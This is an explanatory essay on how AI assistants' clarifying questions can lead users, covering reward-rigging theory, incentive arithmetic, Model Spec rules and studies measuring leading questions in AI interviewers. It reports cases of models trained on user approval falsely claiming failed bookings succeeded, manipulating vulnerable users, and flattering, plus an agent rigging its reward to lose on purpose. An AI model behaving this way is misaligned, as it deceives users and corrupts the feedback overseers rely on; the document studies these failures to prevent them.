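The system must also avoid counting repeated weak evidence as new. Suppose it asks three similar questions about a summary and gets a bare "yes" to each. If it treats the answers as independent, its confidence rises from 77 percent after the first answer to 92 and then 97 percent. But if the same people agree each time, the second and third answers add no information, and its confidence should stay at 77 percent.

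## When the system benefits from a particular answer

The leading questions described so far are accidents. A model writes "You want a summary, right?" because it has worded its own guess as a question, and it gains nothing if the user says yes. The risk is greater when the system benefits more from one answer than another. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which scores what a system does and adjusts it to score higher. If the score depends on what the user asks for, the system can score higher by asking questions that change the request, without doing better work.

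### The child who picks which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out the theory of this problem for agents that learn their reward function, the rule that scores their behaviour, while already trying to score well by it. In the paper's running example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent, and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so it gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1.

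Whether the child can cheat depends on how the parents would answer. If both would give the same answer and the child doesn't know what it is, asking either one reveals it. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker", but when the parents disagree, the outcome still depends on whom the child asks.

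The formal definitions separate these cases. Let *h* be the full history of the agent's actions and observations, and let *P*(*R* | *h*) be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function *R* after *h*. The average reward function after *h* is *e*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *h*) · *R*.

- The process is **unriggable** if Σ *P*(*h* | *π*) · *e*(*h*) is the same for every policy *π*, meaning every rule the agent could use to choose its actions. This must hold from any point partway through as well as from the start.
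- The process is **riggable** if that sum depends on the policy.
- The process is **uninfluenceable** if *P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) · *P*(*μ* | *h*), where *μ* is the environment. The environment alone settles the goal, and the history is only evidence about the environment.

If the parents agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable. If they are known to disagree, it is riggable. If their answers are independent of each other, it is unriggable but still influenceable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, for the same reason that a system that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect asking a question to make it more confident in a summary.

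An agent with a riggable process may act against every goal it could have. If asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point whichever career results, the child still asks her, because banking then gives 10 − 1 = 9 points and medicine gives only 1. Yet asking the father would be better for either a banker or a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice when it maximizes its expected score.

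An agent can still behave perversely when its learning process is unriggable. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the rewards because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

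The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money was worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent treated the two goals as equally likely. For comparison, a "counterfactual" agent adopted whatever goal the mother would name if asked, which the researchers counted as the correct goal.

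| What the agent knows about the parents | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Score by its own reckoning | Score on the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
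| They agree, but on an unknown career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only when she actually replies. In the second, it avoids a question for the opposite reason. Both look like ordinary behaviour to an observer, who would see the first as careful and the second as efficient.

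### The same incentive in the forty-page report

Suppose a system scores 10 for delivering a requested summary and 6 for delivering requested tighter wording, perhaps because summaries get better ratings. Half the users want each. If the system asks a neutral question, everyone answers truthfully and the average score is 8. Suppose it asks "You want a summary, right?" instead, and 30 percent of the users who wanted tighter wording say yes. Then 65 users in 100 ask for a summary, and the average score rises to 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 = 8.6. But if the summary is worth nothing to the 15 users who changed their answer, the real average value is only 0.50 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 = 7.1.

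The table also includes two other questions. One leads 30 percent of the summary group to choose tighter wording. The other is so confusing that 30 percent of each group give the wrong answer, as might happen with "Don't you want a summary?"

| Question | Users who get a summary | System's score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Leads towards a summary | 65% | 8.6 | 7.1 |
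| Leads towards tighter wording | 35% | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Confuses both groups | 50% | 8.0 | 5.6 |

The score rewards leading in only one direction, so training on it would produce a consistent slant. It also doesn't penalize the confusing question, which does the most damage. If the neutral and confusing questions were the only options, the process would be unriggable but influenceable. The system would then choose the confusing question if it were slightly quicker to ask, just as the agent on the grid chose the nearer parent.

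The loss depends on how much an unwanted summary is worth to the users the leading question persuaded. If it is worth 6 points to them, they are no worse off than with tighter wording, and if it is worth more, they are better off. But a system can't use this to justify a leading question unless it has evidence of the summary's value besides the "yes" it prompted.

A system that accounts for acquiescence no longer has an incentive to ask the leading question. Only 77 percent of the users who say yes want a summary, so the system expects a summary to earn 7.7 after a "yes" and estimates that the leading question will earn 7.1 overall. It would then choose the neutral question. This only works if the program that assigns the score also accounts for acquiescence. If the program counts every "yes" as true, the leading question earns 8.6 in training regardless of the system's estimate.

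A system can also benefit from not asking. If it writes a summary without asking, the summary has an even chance of being right and an expected score of 5, which is less than the 6 for tighter wording the user has confirmed. But if tighter wording scored only 4, a system that expected the user to request it would score higher on average by writing the summary without asking.

### Where the pressure could come from

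The best evidence that training can teach a model to steer people with questions comes from training on user approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wants to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to discourage the user with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

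That last question is like the child's choice of parent, because the model can satisfy a user who has decided to stay at home but not one who wants to fly.

The experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. The researchers chose tasks in which they expected manipulation, and in this one they assumed that all users gave feedback that rewarded it. They argue that a few such users may be enough for a model to learn manipulation. In a therapy task, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2 percent of users whose background suggested they were gullible, while treating the others properly. If the same happened with clarifying questions, a test on typical users could miss the leading questions. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some tasks but produced subtler manipulation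 in others.

*SpecEval* (2025) reports that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in April 2025, made the model excessively sycophantic, and that OpenAI linked this to changes meant to make better use of user feedback. The problem was flattery and agreement, so it supports the idea that approval distorts behaviour but does not show that approval distorts the questions a model asks.

Rewards for short conversations are a more speculative source of pressure. "You want a summary, right?" takes a second to answer, while "What do you need the shorter version for?" takes some thought. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a reward that depended on this kind of effort. The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question that the user considered but couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each that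 would require the user to look something up. With this reward, 76 percent of sessions on a programming task counted as low in effort, compared with 38 percent for an agent trained only on the other rewards.

That agent would have gained nothing by leading the user. A question counted as easy if its answer was in the complete version of the request, which only the simulated user could see, so adding "right?" didn't reduce the penalty for asking. A separate reward compared the finished work with a known solution, so a false "yes" would have lost the agent more reward than it saved. A developer who penalized every turn and treated the user's last "yes" as proof of success would have neither safeguard. Such a developer's system would plausibly learn to lead users, though this is a prediction rather than an observed result.

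The same applies to rewards for completed tasks. An agent that handles plain text well and tables badly will finish more jobs if users agree to drop the tables, and asking "Shall I leave out the tables to keep it simple?" would encourage them to agree. The booking experiment comes closest to showing this, although the model there was rewarded for approval, and completing tasks helped only because users liked it. The model that Deng and colleagues trained also exploited a flaw in its reward, but it did so with vague questions rather than leading ones.

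A company can make an assistant serve its sales interests without any training, by writing them into the assistant's instructions. A shop that earns more on its Pro laptops can tell its assistant to ask "Would you like to see our Pro range?" before asking what the customer will use the laptop for. Customers expect this from human salespeople, but they may not expect it from an assistant that presents its question as an attempt to understand them.

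### Whether OpenAI's rules cover the wording of questions

Three rules in the October 2025 *Model Spec* bear on these incentives. The first, "No other objectives", forbids OpenAI's models to pursue any goal that their instructions don't entail, such as revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other model providers. Neither users nor developers can override this rule. In the accompanying example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply says that the free plan may be enough.

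The rule doesn't stop the shop, because the shop's instruction makes selling a legitimate goal. In another example, a developer tells a model working for "Acme store" to steer customers who ask about competitors towards Acme's products, and OpenAI approves of the model doing so. In the approved reply, the model refuses to sell the competitor's product and offers to describe Acme's similar ones, so the customer can at least see the steering. The customer can't see it when a clarifying question leaves out the cheaper laptop without saying so.

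Under the rule on agendas, a model must never steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and selective emphasis and omission can be ways of steering. A model would seem to break this rule if it left tighter wording off a menu because that wording scores badly. But if a model adds "right?" because training favoured the habit, it may have no goal that an inspector could find.

The third rule, on honesty, comes closest to addressing how questions are worded. A model must not covertly pursue goals in a way that materially influences "interaction patterns" without disclosure and consent. A sequence of questions designed to reach a sale is surely an interaction pattern. However, the developer can override the rule with an explicit instruction, and consent has to come from "the relevant authority level", which may be the developer's, so the customer might never hear about it.

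None of the three covers how to word a question, and an approved reply elsewhere in the document shows why that matters. A user asks for flights, a hotel and transport for a business trip to London, paid for through a saved travel account. The model lists its plan and asks "does this sound right?" The plan includes a total budget of $4,000, which wasn't in the request. A user who skims the list and says yes has authorized that budget. OpenAI's model presumably has no stake in the amount, so the reply breaks no rule about agendas, but a travel company on commission would benefit from asking the same question.

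A rule about what the developer rewards would take effect earlier than a rule about what the model may do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "No other objectives" as including such a rule, a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This would exclude the crudest commercial pressure. It does less to prevent the developer from rewarding the model for winning approval, because a thumbs-up looks like evidence of benefit even when the model talked the user into accepting the summary they approved. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the *Model Spec*, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

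### Scoring against something the question can't change

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to tie the score to something the system can't control. They compare three instructions to an agent. "Maximize the reward written in this envelope an hour ago" is safe, because the agent can't change what was written then. "Maximize the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" gives the agent a reason to write its own. "Maximize the reward that would have been in it if we had never switched you on" is also safe, because nothing the agent writes can affect that reward.

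The general recipe is to choose a default policy *π* and define the goal as what the system would have learned by following it:

*P*(*R* | *μ*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *π*, *μ*) · *P*(*R* | *h*)

The system may then ask any question, but its questions can only help it find out what the default would have revealed. For the report, the default could be a neutral question. More simply, users in a training study could write down what they want before the assistant says anything, and the scoring program could compare the finished document with that note. The leading question would then score 7.1 and the neutral one 8.

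Training with simulated users already works like this, mainly because a simulated user needs something to answer from. Sun and colleagues hid a precise request behind the vague one. Deng and colleagues trained one version of their system by scoring its questions against a fixed goal and another by having a model judge the quality of each question. Both versions completed 18.3 percent of the shopping tasks, the kind used in training. On the unfamiliar airline tasks, the fixed-goal version completed 17.3 percent and the judged-quality version 8.0 percent. The airline set is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result gives no reason to think that the fixed goal, which is the safer reward, makes a system less useful.

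Real users are harder to fit into this scheme because they change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the goal has to be settled rigorously in advance. But a user might write "summary" in the note, then hear a question about the budget tables and realize the board needs them. A system trained to honour the note would still produce a summary.

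If the user hasn't decided what they want, there may be nothing to write in the note. The simulated user that Montazeralghaem and colleagues built says "I don't know" when its profile doesn't contain the answer, and Sun and colleagues penalized their agent 0.1 for a question with that result. Both choices are reasonable when the question is about a fact or a preference the user has already settled. But if the user is still undecided, they would teach a system to avoid the subjects on which the user might most need help.

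A default question doesn't solve this. If asking about the board leads a user to tighter wording and asking about page count leads the same user to a summary, whoever chooses the default question also chooses which document the user gets. The grid experiment avoided this problem because the researchers decided in advance that the mother's answer was correct. The agent that asked the father scored 2.45 on the correct goal only because of that decision. If they had chosen the father's answer, it would have scored the full 5.2.

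*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight notions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. This is a reason to doubt that a cleverer definition will help. For example, scoring the report by what the user wants afterwards rewards the system for asking a question that talks them into it, while scoring it only by what they wanted beforehand gives the system no credit for asking a question that helps them decide.

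For open wants, developers can instead try to remove the system's stake in the answer. If summaries and tightened texts both earned 8 points on average, the system would gain nothing by steering users from one to the other. A developer could approximate this by rating each summary against other summaries and each tightened text against other tightened texts, so that the general popularity of summaries doesn't affect the ratings. However, the system would no longer learn when one kind of document really does serve people better. It could also still lead users by accident, because slanted questions wouldn't lower its score.

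## Whether AI systems ask leading questions, and how this is measured

Training could teach an assistant to lead its users, but that doesn't show how often assistants do it now. The most direct measurements are of AI interviewers, which question people for market research, opinion polling and social science. Researchers who build them have a strong reason to check for leading questions, which can ruin their data.

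An interviewer only has to find out what someone thinks, while an assistant has to produce a document, which often gives it a reason to put its best guess into the question. Assistants may therefore lead more often than these measurements suggest.

### Grading questions for cleanness

Cairns-Lee and colleagues, who identified the three features of leading questions, also devised a cleanness rating, which grades how much an interviewer adds to what the other person has said. A "clean" question adds as little as possible. *SparkMe* describes five grades, which the table illustrates with a user who has written "Make this report shorter. It's for the board."

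| Grade | What the question does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongly leading | Suggests a specific answer, and the reply raises doubt about whether it is the person's own | "You want a summary, right?" "I suppose so." |
| 2. Mildly leading | Suggests a direction, but the reply shows no sign that the person gave in | "You want a summary, right?" "Yes, one page, so they can read it before the vote." |
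| 3. Contextually clean | Follows the person's own logic and adds little | "What will the board use it for?" |
| 4. Clean repeat | Repeats or rephrases what the person said | "You'd like a shorter report for the board?" |
| 5. Classically clean | Uses only the person's words, in a standard form | "Is there anything else about 'shorter'?" |

The same question appears in the first two rows because the grade depends partly on the reply. This makes sense for reviewing a finished interview, where the concern is whether the answers can be trusted. The rating is less useful for comparing wordings, because a user who cheerfully goes along with a question improves its grade. Someone who wanted tighter wording might still reply "Yes, one page would be great", and a rater would have no reason to suspect that the question had led them.

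A menu such as "A summary, tighter wording or no appendix?" falls somewhere between grades 2 and 3, because it adds options but favours none. The least leading question isn't necessarily the most useful. "Is there anything else about 'shorter'?" doesn't lead the user, but many users wouldn't know how to answer it. An assistant should try to avoid grades 1 and 2, but has little to gain from aiming for grade 5.

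### Two AI interviewers compared

SparkMe is an AI interviewer from Stanford University that plans its questions by simulating how the conversation might continue. Its developers compared it with another AI interviewer, MimiTalk. Each system interviewed 35 people about AI in their work, for up to 45 minutes each. A language model, mR3-Qwen3-14B, then graded the questions for cleanness. The researchers merged grades 3, 4 and 5 because the criteria for those grades are similar, leaving a three-point scale on which 3 means clean.

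SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. A question that isn't clean loses at least one point, so on average at most about 4 percent of SparkMe's questions and 3 percent of MimiTalk's could have been leading. That is one or two questions in a 40-question interview. The model gave the lowest grade to only five questions, two from SparkMe and three from MimiTalk.

The researchers seem to disagree with the model's grade for one of the five. SparkMe told a participant "It's interesting that prompt writing has become an important skill for you" and asked how this had changed their work. The model gave this the lowest grade, meaning strongly leading, but the researchers describe its guidance as mild and the question as largely open. MimiTalk's "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" also got the lowest grade, although it would be harmless if the participant had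 just said that none were.

Mistakes like these make leading look more common than it is. The opposite mistake, grading a leading question as clean, could affect the totals much more, because the model graded almost everything as clean. The researchers compared this model's judgements with people's, but on a different task, judging how well an interview had covered a topic.

Five experts in qualitative research or related fields also read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. They rated each interview from 1 to 5 on how far it left the answers to the participant. A 3 meant that some questions were mildly leading, and a 4 that almost none were leading. SparkMe averaged 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20, but with ten interviews each, the difference could be due to chance. Agreement among the experts was only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect.

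The experts' other ratings suggest a trade-off. They rated SparkMe much higher for building on what participants had said, at 4.00 compared with 2.95, but noted that it sometimes asked long, heavily framed questions with several parts. MimiTalk's questions were shorter and more neutral, but it more often repeated itself or passed over answers worth exploring. An interviewer that interprets an answer to follow it up can easily put that interpretation into the next question, and so can an assistant that tries to show it has understood.

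### Counting leading questions in 450 interviews

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers, including SparkMe and MimiTalk, on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI at work. Each system interviewed 30 people on each topic. All five ran on GPT-5.4 mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions and design.

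Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the transcripts in ten-turn excerpts and labelled each of the interviewer's turns as leading or not. Under its instructions, a question is leading if the wording hints at the answer the interviewer wants or expects, takes something for granted, or pushes the person towards one reply in any other way. This definition suits clarifying questions better than the cleanness rating does, because new content isn't leading in itself, so a balanced list of options could pass, and because the label doesn't depend on the reply.

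Three people with experience in qualitative research checked the labels by judging 100 of the excerpts. Their agreement with each other was 0.68, and the model's agreement with their median judgement was 0.70. The model was therefore about as reliable as another human judge, but the experienced people disagreed fairly often about what counts as leading. A developer could trust such a judge to detect a large difference between two assistants, but shouldn't put much weight on its label for a single question.

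The researchers mainly wanted to know whether simulated interviews can predict real ones. They gave each simulated participant a persona, 200 invented memories, and low, medium or high levels of six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose personal matters. They repeated all 15 studies with these participants. The average number of leading questions per simulated interview correlated at 0.98 with the number in the human studies.

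This correlation shows that the systems that led more in simulation also led more with people, but not that the numbers matched. It may also partly reflect interview length, since longer interviews have room for more leading questions and the simulation also predicted the number of turns well, with a correlation of 0.94.

Counting leading questions measures the interviewer's behaviour, not whether participants follow its lead. When the simulated participants ran on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, the average correlation across all 12 measures fell from 0.86 to 0.62, but for leading questions it was still 0.93. An interviewer that tends to lead apparently does so with almost any partner. A developer can therefore use little compute to estimate which assistants ask the most leading questions.

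### Telling an interviewer to stay neutral

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems interview people in Germany about migration policy, by text or voice. They instructed the AI interviewer to remain neutral and follow up without steering people towards a preferred answer. On average, respondents rated the interviewer as impartial, and fewer than 1 percent reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour.

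These ratings suggest that the interviewer didn't seem partisan, but they are weak evidence that it didn't ask leading questions. Respondents would notice an interviewer that argued for stricter borders, but they might not notice that the question "What worries you most about migration?" assumes something worries them. The ratings also come from only 571 of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview, because the rest didn't complete one that the researchers could match to their survey.

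Everyone answered the standard survey on migration after the interview, so it can't show whether the interview changed their views. Comparing people's opinions before and after the interview would have been more revealing. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that the interview may have affected the survey answers and recommend varying the order in future.

The researchers also found that instructions tested on one model may not work on another. When they tried GPT-5, which came out shortly before the study, the interviewer lost focus and asked far too many follow-up questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the problem isn't specific to them. A measured rate of leading questions applies only to the model and instructions tested, so developers need to measure it again when they change either.

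There is little evidence on whether AI interviewers ask more leading questions than human interviewers. The SparkMe paper lists the lack of a comparison with expert human interviewers as a limitation, and Ivey and colleagues compared only AI systems. According to Wuttke and colleagues, earlier research found that AI interviewers performed about as well as students but gathered less rich data than experts. These findings concern interviewing as a whole, so an AI interviewer could match a student overall and still ask more or fewer leading questions.

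### What simulated users hide

Benchmarks for clarifying questions usually score the final result, which should expose harmful leading questions. But many use a simulated user whose intent is fixed and perfectly clear, as in the work on the REVOIR method and the LHAW workplace tasks. If such a user wants tighter wording and the system asks "You want a summary, right?", the user will probably say no and explain what it wants.

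A leading question then doesn't lower the system's score, and can even look like the best choice. Suppose a benchmark has 100 simulated users who correct every wrong guess but are realistically vague, so that only 70 of them answer an open question clearly. As before, half of the users want a summary. With the leading question, all 100 get the right document, because those who don't want a summary say what they want instead. With the open question, the 70 who answer clearly get the right document. If the system writes a summary for the other 30, half of them do too. That makes 85, so the leading question scores higher on the benchmark.

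Suppose that a share *s* of the 50 users who want something else say yes anyway. The leading question then produces the right document for 100 − 50*s* users. At *s* = 0.3, both questions produce the right document for 85 users, and at higher values of *s* the open question is better. A benchmark whose users never agree falsely implicitly sets *s* to zero.

Ivey and colleagues built simulated participants, and those with a poor memory are the closest thing to a suggestible user in these tests. Under its instructions, when a question presupposes a detail, such a participant "often accepts it rather than checking", while a participant with a good memory corrects the interviewer. This is more realistic, but the researchers didn't measure how often real people accept such details. When experts judged each participant's memory from the transcripts, their ratings agreed with the assigned level at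 only 0.27, partly because the experts couldn't see the memories.

A simulated user can be suggestible even if nobody designed it to be. *SparkMe* describes simulated interviewees that have a fixed background and are encouraged in their instructions to add their own opinions and insights. In one interview with a simulated lawyer, the interviewer suggested thinking of AI as a "stress test" for the lawyer's reasoning and asked how the lawyer intentionally designed interactions to get the most from it. The lawyer replied that they treated AI as "a deliberate stress test" and described how.

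A real lawyer might have said that they had never used AI in this way, but the simulated one was allowed to invent an answer, and a language model readily continues an idea it has just been given. The evaluation also rewarded interviewers for drawing out relevant themes beyond the topic guide, so a suggestion that the simulated lawyer adopted could count as a discovery. A benchmark like this may reward leading questions, whereas one where the user's intent is fixed and complete fails to penalize them.

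Simulated users may also object more readily than people do. Ivey and colleagues found that simulated participants who disliked a question tended to tell the interviewer, while human participants often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards. If the same difference holds for wrong guesses, a benchmark that uses simulated users will overestimate how often people correct a leading question.

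Designers who don't know the true rate of false agreement could run a benchmark several times, with the rate set at 0, 10, 30 and 60 percent, and report where the ranking of the systems changes. But the rate should also depend on the question's wording, since "You want a summary, right?" presumably gets more false agreement than a neutral list of options. Only data from real people can show how large that difference is.

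### Recording the intent before the question

The experiment proposed earlier, in which people write down what they want before they hear a question, would compare wordings that researchers have chosen. Finding out how much an existing assistant leads its users requires testing the questions it writes itself:

1. Participants bring a document and a request, and privately record what they want and how sure they are. The assistant doesn't see this record.
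2. The assistant writes its clarifying question, which the researchers hold back.
3. An editor rewrites the question neutrally, and other people check that it still asks for the same information.
4. Half of the participants, chosen at random, see the assistant's wording and the rest see the neutral version.
5. The assistant uses the answer to finish the task, and the researchers compare the record with both the answer and the document.

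Checking both the answer and the document shows where a participant's intent was lost. The table lists the possible results for a participant who recorded that they wanted tighter wording.

| Answer to the assistant | Finished document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter wording | Tightened text | The assistant understood and followed the request |
| Tighter wording | Summary | The assistant ignored or misread a correct answer |
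| Summary | Summary | The question led the participant, or they changed their mind |
| Summary | Tightened text | The assistant doubted the answer and recovered the intent, or was lucky |

Nobody can tell which of the third row's two explanations applies to a single participant, but comparing the groups can separate them on average. If 20 percent of those who saw the assistant's wording changed from tighter wording to a summary, and 10 percent of those who saw the neutral version did, the assistant's wording accounts for about 10 such changes in every 100 participants who saw it.

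The number of people the researchers need would depend heavily on which questions they test. Suppose that 4 percent of an assistant's questions are leading, close to the upper limit for SparkMe, and that each of these doubles the chance of a departure from the record, from 10 to 20 percent. Across all conversations, the average would rise only from 10 to 10.4 percent. By the formula given for the earlier experiment, detecting this rise would take about 90,000 people per group. Testing only the leading questions would take about 200 per group.

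A judge model could pick out those questions, but it would miss some, so the researchers should also test a sample of questions that the judge did not flag. If people's answers differ from their records more often after these questions than after the neutral versions, the judge is missing wording that affects answers. The results would also give benchmark designers a measured rate of false agreement for each kind of wording, which they could build into their simulated users.

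### Participants who haven't decided

This test works best when participants know what they want. An undecided participant has nothing definite to record and, if the researchers insist, may write "summary" because it comes to mind first. If a question then helped them make a better choice, the test would count that question as a failure.

The record should therefore allow "I don't know", and the researchers should separately analyse the participants who give that answer. They can still use random assignment to measure how much the wording influenced this group. For example, if 70 percent choose a summary after the assistant's question and 50 percent after the neutral version, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points.

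This comparison can't show which group ended up with the better document. The neutral version may have influenced people too, so the 50 percent who chose a summary after it aren't a measure of what undecided users wanted. The gap would still help a developer decide how carefully to word a question, because one that changes the choice of 20 undecided users in 100 needs much more care than one that changes the choice of two.
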